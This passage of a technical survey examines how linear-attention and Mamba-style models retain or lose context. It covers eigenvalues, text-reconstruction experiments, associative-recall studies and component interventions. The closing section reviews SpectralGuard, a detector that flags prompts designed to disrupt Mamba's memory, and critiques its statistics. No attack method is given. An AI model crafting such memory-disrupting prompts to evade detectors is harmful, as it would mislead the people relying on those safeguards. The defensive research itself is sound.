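| Kimi Delta Attention | $(I - \beta kk^\top)\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha)$ | real |
| RWKV-7 | $\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha) - k(v\odot k)^\top$ | real |
| DeltaProduct | $\prod_j(I - \beta_jk_jk_j^\top)$ | complex pairs possible |
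| Mamba-3 | decay and rotation of each pair | $\rho e^{\pm i\theta}$ |

In Gated DeltaNet, the scalar gates factor out of the product:

$$A_T\cdots A_1 = \left(\prod_t\alpha_t\right)\left(I - \beta_Tk_Tk_T^\top\right)\cdots\left(I - \beta_1k_1k_1^\top\right).$$

We can read the gates on their own, as in Mamba-2. The remaining factors never lengthen the state when $\beta$ is between 0 and 2, so the gates give an upper limit on how much survives. The half-lives that Li, Lou and Li measured in Qwen3.8-27B are upper limits because content that a later key overwrites disappears sooner.

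This separation isn't available for Kimi Delta Attention, because a gate that differs between channels doesn't commute with the correction along the key. According to *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), the advantage is that the layer can preserve some features of its keys while discarding others faster. Even so, Liang and Song show that all the eigenvalues of a single transition are real and lie between 0 and 1 when the gates are positive and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1.

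Siems and colleagues found that complex eigenvalues become possible if the gates may be negative and $\beta$ may reach 2. A gate of −1 on one channel is a reflection, and combining it with the reflection along the key gives a rotation. With gates of −1 and 1 and the key $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, for example, the transition is a quarter turn. One layer of this model, Complex KDA, can track every rearrangement of four objects, but not of five if transitions never lengthen the state and the state takes only finitely many values. In language modelling, a version with 1.3 billion parameters performed about as well as the ordinary one.

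The rotations in Mamba-3 are more limited in this respect because they always turn the same pairs of numbers, and rotations in the same plane give the same result in any order. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) therefore adds a reflection whose direction depends on the input. The modified model was better than standard Mamba-3 at tracking rearrangements of five objects and at a simulated shell game, in which it had to follow objects as they changed places.

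## What Mamba retains of a text, measured directly

A token's full weight in a layer's output combines decay with writing and reading, but it describes only one linear layer. The model's ability to still use the token also depends on the surrounding layers. Researchers have tested this by decoding texts from Mamba's state and by intervening on the components that perform recall.

### Rebuilding a text from the state

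Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, trained one copy of Mamba (the decoder) to reconstruct text that another copy (the encoder) had read. The encoder is a released model with frozen weights. The decoder starts from the encoder's final state in every layer, including the last few inputs in the short convolutions, and writes out the text token by token. The models had 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the researchers trained a separate decoder for each text length, from 4 to 256 tokens.

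The table gives results for the smallest model. The score is an F1 measure of the overlap between the original text and its reconstruction, out of 100.

| Type of text | 4 tokens | 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed held-out text | 98.6 | 66.6 |
| Web pages | – | 69.7 |
| Mathematics problems | 99.9 | 41.6 |
| Tweets in Standard American English | 99.7 | 65.3 |
| Matching tweets in African American Vernacular English | 99.6 | 59.7 |
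| Random number tokens | – | 0.5 |

In news text, reconstructions from the 130-million-parameter model omitted 50.8% of numbers and 35.8% of organisation names. Those from the largest model omitted 22.7% and 12.3%. The decoder recovered organisation names significantly less well than place names, but not significantly less well than words that aren't names. When it replaced one number with another, most of the characters were usually wrong, so the state may retain that a number occurred but not which one.

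Hossain and colleagues report that the decoder omitted tokens at the beginning of a text up to six times as often as those at the end, as expected if memory decays. But the caption of the accompanying plot describes more errors at later positions. Both could be true if they refer to different measures, because a decoder that writes from left to right can accumulate errors as it goes.

### Why decay rates alone don't predict these losses

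Suppose two texts are identical except that one has "42" where the other has "the". In Mamba's first layer, the step size $\Delta$ depends only on the current token and the three before it, which is the span of the short convolution. The decay factors are therefore the same in both texts from the fourth token after the word onwards. They may differ in deeper layers, which depend on more context, but a channel's stored decay rate is the same for a number as for an article.

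Whole passages of mathematical text will fade faster than passages of web text if they produce larger step sizes $\Delta$. Hossain and colleagues didn't measure $\Delta$, so this remains possible.

Interference, which Chen and colleagues blamed for Mamba-2's failures on long texts, can lose a token even without decay. All the channels of a Mamba layer share a write direction $B_s$ with 16 components. If token $s$ writes the vector $u_s$ in a direction of length 1 and nothing fades, reading in the direction $B_i$ returns

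$$u_i + \sum_{s \ne i}(B_s^\top B_i)\,u_s.$$

For random directions, each product in brackets is typically about 1/4. Fifteen other tokens of equal strength then produce an error about as large as $u_i$, and 255 produce one four times as large. Trained directions aren't random, and a decoder can combine many layers, so the real error should be smaller. But the error still grows with the length of the text, and uniform decay doesn't change its size relative to the signal, because both shrink together. Tokens with similar representations are the easiest to confuse, so an error too small to turn "the" into "Reuters" may still turn 42 into 57.

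The total size of the state is a less likely limit. The smallest model has about 590,000 numbers in its recurrent states, while specifying 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes only about 4,000 bits. But pretraining doesn't train the model to store tokens in a recoverable form, so much of that space may serve other purposes.

The reconstructions also depend on how predictable the text is. The decoder is a language model, so it can often predict a missing article from the surrounding words, but not a telephone number. Consistent with this, Hossain and colleagues found more omissions in texts to which Mamba assigned a low probability. Their omission rate compares how often a token occurs in the originals and in the reconstructions, so a "the" lost in one place and added in another counts as retained. They did not compare random numbers with equally random words, so their result for random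 numbers doesn't separate the effect of numbers from that of randomness.

They suggest that rarity in the pretraining data contributes to the losses. In a sample of that data, each distinct numeral occurred 14 times on average, compared with about 16,000 times for each determiner. But frequency doesn't explain the whole ranking, because the largest model lost punctuation more often than nouns even though each distinct punctuation token was about 20 times as frequent.

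Some errors probably come from the decoder. When the input was a single repeated token, the reconstruction nearly always contained the right token, but the decoder got the number of repetitions right only for runs of four. For runs of eight or more, it usually kept generating tokens until the 300-token limit. A memory that spans hundreds of tokens can't have faded after eight, so the decoder may not have learned when to stop.

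### The first fact and the last

A decoder may extract information that the model never uses. Airlangga and colleagues tested Falcon Mamba 7B's own recall with their lists of short facts. For every list length they tried, the model recalled the first and last facts best and those in the middle worst.

Decay explains why the last facts are recalled better, since they have faded over fewer steps. When the researchers put random tokens between the list and the question, accuracy fell at every position, especially for the most recent facts. This also fits an explanation based on timescales. Only the recent facts were still present in the fast modes, and the extra tokens multiply everything in a fast mode by the same factor, which is close to zero. The random tokens also write to the state, so interference may have contributed.

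Decay accumulates with every later token, so no mode in any channel retains a larger share of the first fact than of the tenth. The first fact's advantage must therefore come from stronger writing to the state, less interference or a more favourable readout.

Recalling the first fact still depends on slow channels. Recall dropped sharply when Airlangga and colleagues erased these channels, and this result held for several definitions of high retention. In Mamba-1.4B, they had to use looser thresholds and intervene in more layers. The effect was smaller for lists of 32 facts, probably because the model already recalled the first fact poorly. Cumulative decay therefore helps identify the channels that carry early items, but it doesn't explain why the model recalls early items better than middle ones.

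The empty initial state may be part of the reason. When Airlangga and colleagues filled the starting state of layer 31 with random numbers between 0 and 1, recall of the middle facts improved and the curve became flatter.

They also found that recall of the middle facts was worse when every fact used the same verb, and they attribute this to $\Delta$. In artificial sequences, the average $\Delta$ was lower when a token recurred more often. A lower $\Delta$ slows decay, which alone would suggest better memory for repetitive lists, but it also weakens writes, which could account for the worse recall. A simpler explanation is that the question repeats the verb, so a different verb in each fact gives the model a second cue. The evidence on $\Delta$ is also inconsistent, because the paper describes the trend in the early layers in two different ways.

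### Linking a key to its value

To answer a question about a list of key-value pairs, a model has to link each key to its value, store the pair and retrieve it later. Decay rates mainly affect storage. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) located linking and retrieval in small two-layer models trained on sequences of 32 pairs followed by one query.

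They replaced the relevant key in the input with a wrong one, which made the model answer incorrectly. They then restored the original second-layer input at a single position. If restoring it at the value's position brings back the correct answer, the first layer had attached the key to the value there. If restoring it at the query's position does so, the first layer had already retrieved the answer. The table gives the probability of the correct answer for models of width 256. The model called Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention.

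| Model | Original | Wrong key | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | 4.8% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

Interventions inside Mamba's first layer showed that the short convolution links each key to its value. In nine of the ten models that had learned the task, it carried the key's information to the next key, where its four-token window covers the whole previous pair. The recurrence then stores the pair and retrieves it. Models without a convolution, or with one that spanned only one token, failed almost completely.

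None of this can be read from the eigenvalues. The interventions also don't measure how long the recurrence could hold the pair. The distance in this task is at most about 65 tokens. A mode with a time constant of 100 tokens retains about half its amplitude over that distance, so slow enough modes are easy to obtain.

Mamba doesn't need the convolution for every kind of recall. In a second task, where keys and values come from a tree-structured grammar and need not be adjacent, Mamba without a convolution still gave the correct answer a probability of 93.4%. Restoring the activations at the value's position repaired the answer in this task, so the model used the two-layer method that attention uses instead.

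Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, reached a different conclusion even about the standard task. After careful tuning, their one-layer Mamba scored 99% on multi-query recall with the convolution and 98% without it. One-layer attention scored 2% without a convolution and 99% with one.

Across more than 3,000 runs, they found that Mamba learns recall only within a narrow range of learning rates, which earlier comparisons could easily have missed. They found the same sensitivity in a copying task. A 12-layer Mamba of width 1,024 scored 0% on that task. Doubling its depth raised the score to 16%, while widening it to match the deeper model's parameter count raised it to 100%. A failed model's spectrum can't show whether a different learning rate or a wider state would have solved the task.

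Decay could still explain why Mamba's training is so sensitive to the learning rate. DeltaNet was much less sensitive, and Okpekpe and Orvieto suggest this is because its transition matrices needn't shrink the error signal during backpropagation, while Mamba's do. They didn't test this by changing the decay alone.

Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tested the components separately in one-layer models with a state of 1,024 numbers. With 32 pairs to recall, adding a convolution raised accuracy from 51.8% to 98.3% in Gated DeltaNet and from 15.1% to 59.2% in their version of Mamba-2. Without a convolution, tuning the learning rate brought Gated DeltaNet to 87.0%, but Mamba-2 never exceeded 17.2%. Tuning explains part of the disagreement, and the rest may come from differences in model width, task format and the version of Mamba.

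Removing the decay gate made no significant difference. Over 20 runs each, Gated DeltaNet averaged 51.8% and DeltaNet, which has no gate, averaged 56.1%. Four DeltaNet runs and no Gated DeltaNet runs came close to solving the task, but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

### Interference that looks like forgetting

Boesch and Wee then gave two-layer models an apparently easier task with only four pairs, followed by distracting tokens in the same format and a single query. Gated DeltaNet with a convolution, Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 all scored about 2%, which is chance, at lengths of 64, 128 and 256 tokens, while attention scored 100%.

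Four pairs can't have exceeded the capacity of a model that had handled 32. Boesch and Wee also argue against decay, which should have made accuracy fall gradually with distance. They blame interference. With one query per sequence, the models got too little training signal to learn to store the pairs and ignore the rest.

Experiments that changed only the training support them. When they varied the distance between the pairs and the query during training, seven of ten runs exceeded 80% at a length of 64. When they asked about every pair but didn't vary the distance, only one of ten runs succeeded. These runs used a version of Gated DeltaNet that reads the sequence in both directions, but a forward-only version trained with both changes also succeeded in five of ten runs. At 512 tokens, all six runs succeeded when the distance was increased only after the model had learned shorter distances.

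These results rule out a fixed limit of the architecture, but decay could still be the immediate cause of the failures. Training also sets the decay gates, and a model whose memory lasts three tokens would score at chance at both 64 and 256 tokens. Unlike accuracy, cumulative decay measured in the failed and successful runs would show whether the pairs had faded or whether distracting tokens had overwritten or obscured them.

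### A few channels that fetch the answer

In large pretrained models, recall can depend on very few components. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) studied this in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* using MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that the model must answer with a letter. They found two kinds of component in both transformers and state-space models. Gather heads condense each answer option into its last token, and aggregate heads in a later layer collect these summaries at the position where the model must answer.

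They first removed the final layers that the test didn't need, then disabled individual heads. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, disabling either of two heads lowered accuracy from 66% to about 25%, which is chance. Falcon Mamba 7B scored 52% with just four channels kept in its last two remaining layers.

Bick and colleagues trained Mamba-2 layers to imitate the layers of Llama one at a time. The assembled model scored 33% on MMLU, compared with 67% for Llama, but nearly matched Llama on tests that don't require choosing an answer by its letter. Restoring Llama's layer 17 raised the MMLU score to 50%, and restoring only one attention head from that layer raised it to 44%. Restoring most other layers made little difference or lowered the score.

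Bick and colleagues attribute the gap to smoother weighting. The recurrent aggregate heads read both the summary tokens and their neighbours, which adds noise. Decay can't make the heads selective enough, because it always favours later tokens over earlier ones. To pick option B over option D, a head needs read and write weights that distinguish them.

Gather heads and aggregate heads also need different timescales, because a gather head has to reach back over only one answer option and an aggregate head has to reach across all of them. A head with short memory can therefore still be important, as was also the case for the fast heads in Mamba-3. Cumulative decay could be used to identify which channels have enough reach to aggregate, but not which of them do so.

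Two studies of Falcon Mamba 7B, taken together, support this distinction. Airlangga and colleagues found the most long-retention channels in layer 17, whereas Bick and colleagues located the gather and aggregate heads in layers 35 and 36 of 64. The tasks differed, and Bick and colleagues used an instruction-tuned version, but a search for the slowest channels would probably have missed the ones that matter most for MMLU. In Mamba-130M, disabling layers also revealed important ones that didn't stand out by their eigenvalues.

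Bick and colleagues disagree with Arora, Rathi and colleagues about whether recurrent models and transformers recall information in different ways. Bick's group suggests that small models trained on artificial tasks may develop methods that large language models don't use.

### The spectral radius as a warning signal

If fast decay erases what a model has read, a sudden drop in the spectral radius might be a sign that the model is losing its context. *SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) tested this in Mamba-130M, including on prompts designed to disrupt its memory. Across 500 recall prompts, the spectral radius correlated with accuracy at 0.49.

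The average radius in one layer barely differed between ordinary and disruptive prompts (0.9086 and 0.9090), and a detector based on it wrongly flagged 67% of the ordinary ones. A classifier that combined spectral features from all 24 layers wrongly flagged only 6% of ordinary prompts and had an F1 score of 0.96.

The relation to memory length is less convincing. For a radius of 0.98, Bonetto calculates an upper limit of 1.17 million tokens, while the model's recall was limited to about 1,000. The calculated limit can't be right, because a mode at 0.98 falls to a hundred-thousandth of its strength within 570 tokens. A regression on three spectral features, including the average radius, explained only 2% of the variation in accuracy. Bonetto attributes the low figure to a sharp threshold, but a correlation of 0.49 already implies that a linear fit to the same data would explain 24%.

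To test for a causal effect, Bonetto capped the spectral radius while leaving the weights unchanged. A cap of 0.99 reduced accuracy from 100% to 2% when applied to one layer and to 0% when applied to all of them. Yet without a cap, prompts with a radius between 0.85 and 0.95 still had an accuracy of 50% to 80%. The cap rescales every decay factor in a layer and may disrupt the model in ways that a naturally low radius doesn't. Disturbing the model by a similar amount without changing the decay would help separate the effect of a lower radius from that of other disruption.

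A comparison with GPT-2 was inconclusive because a control classifier based only on wording also separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly. Mamba computes its step sizes from the tokens, so a spectral detector could be responding to unusual wording rather than lost memory.
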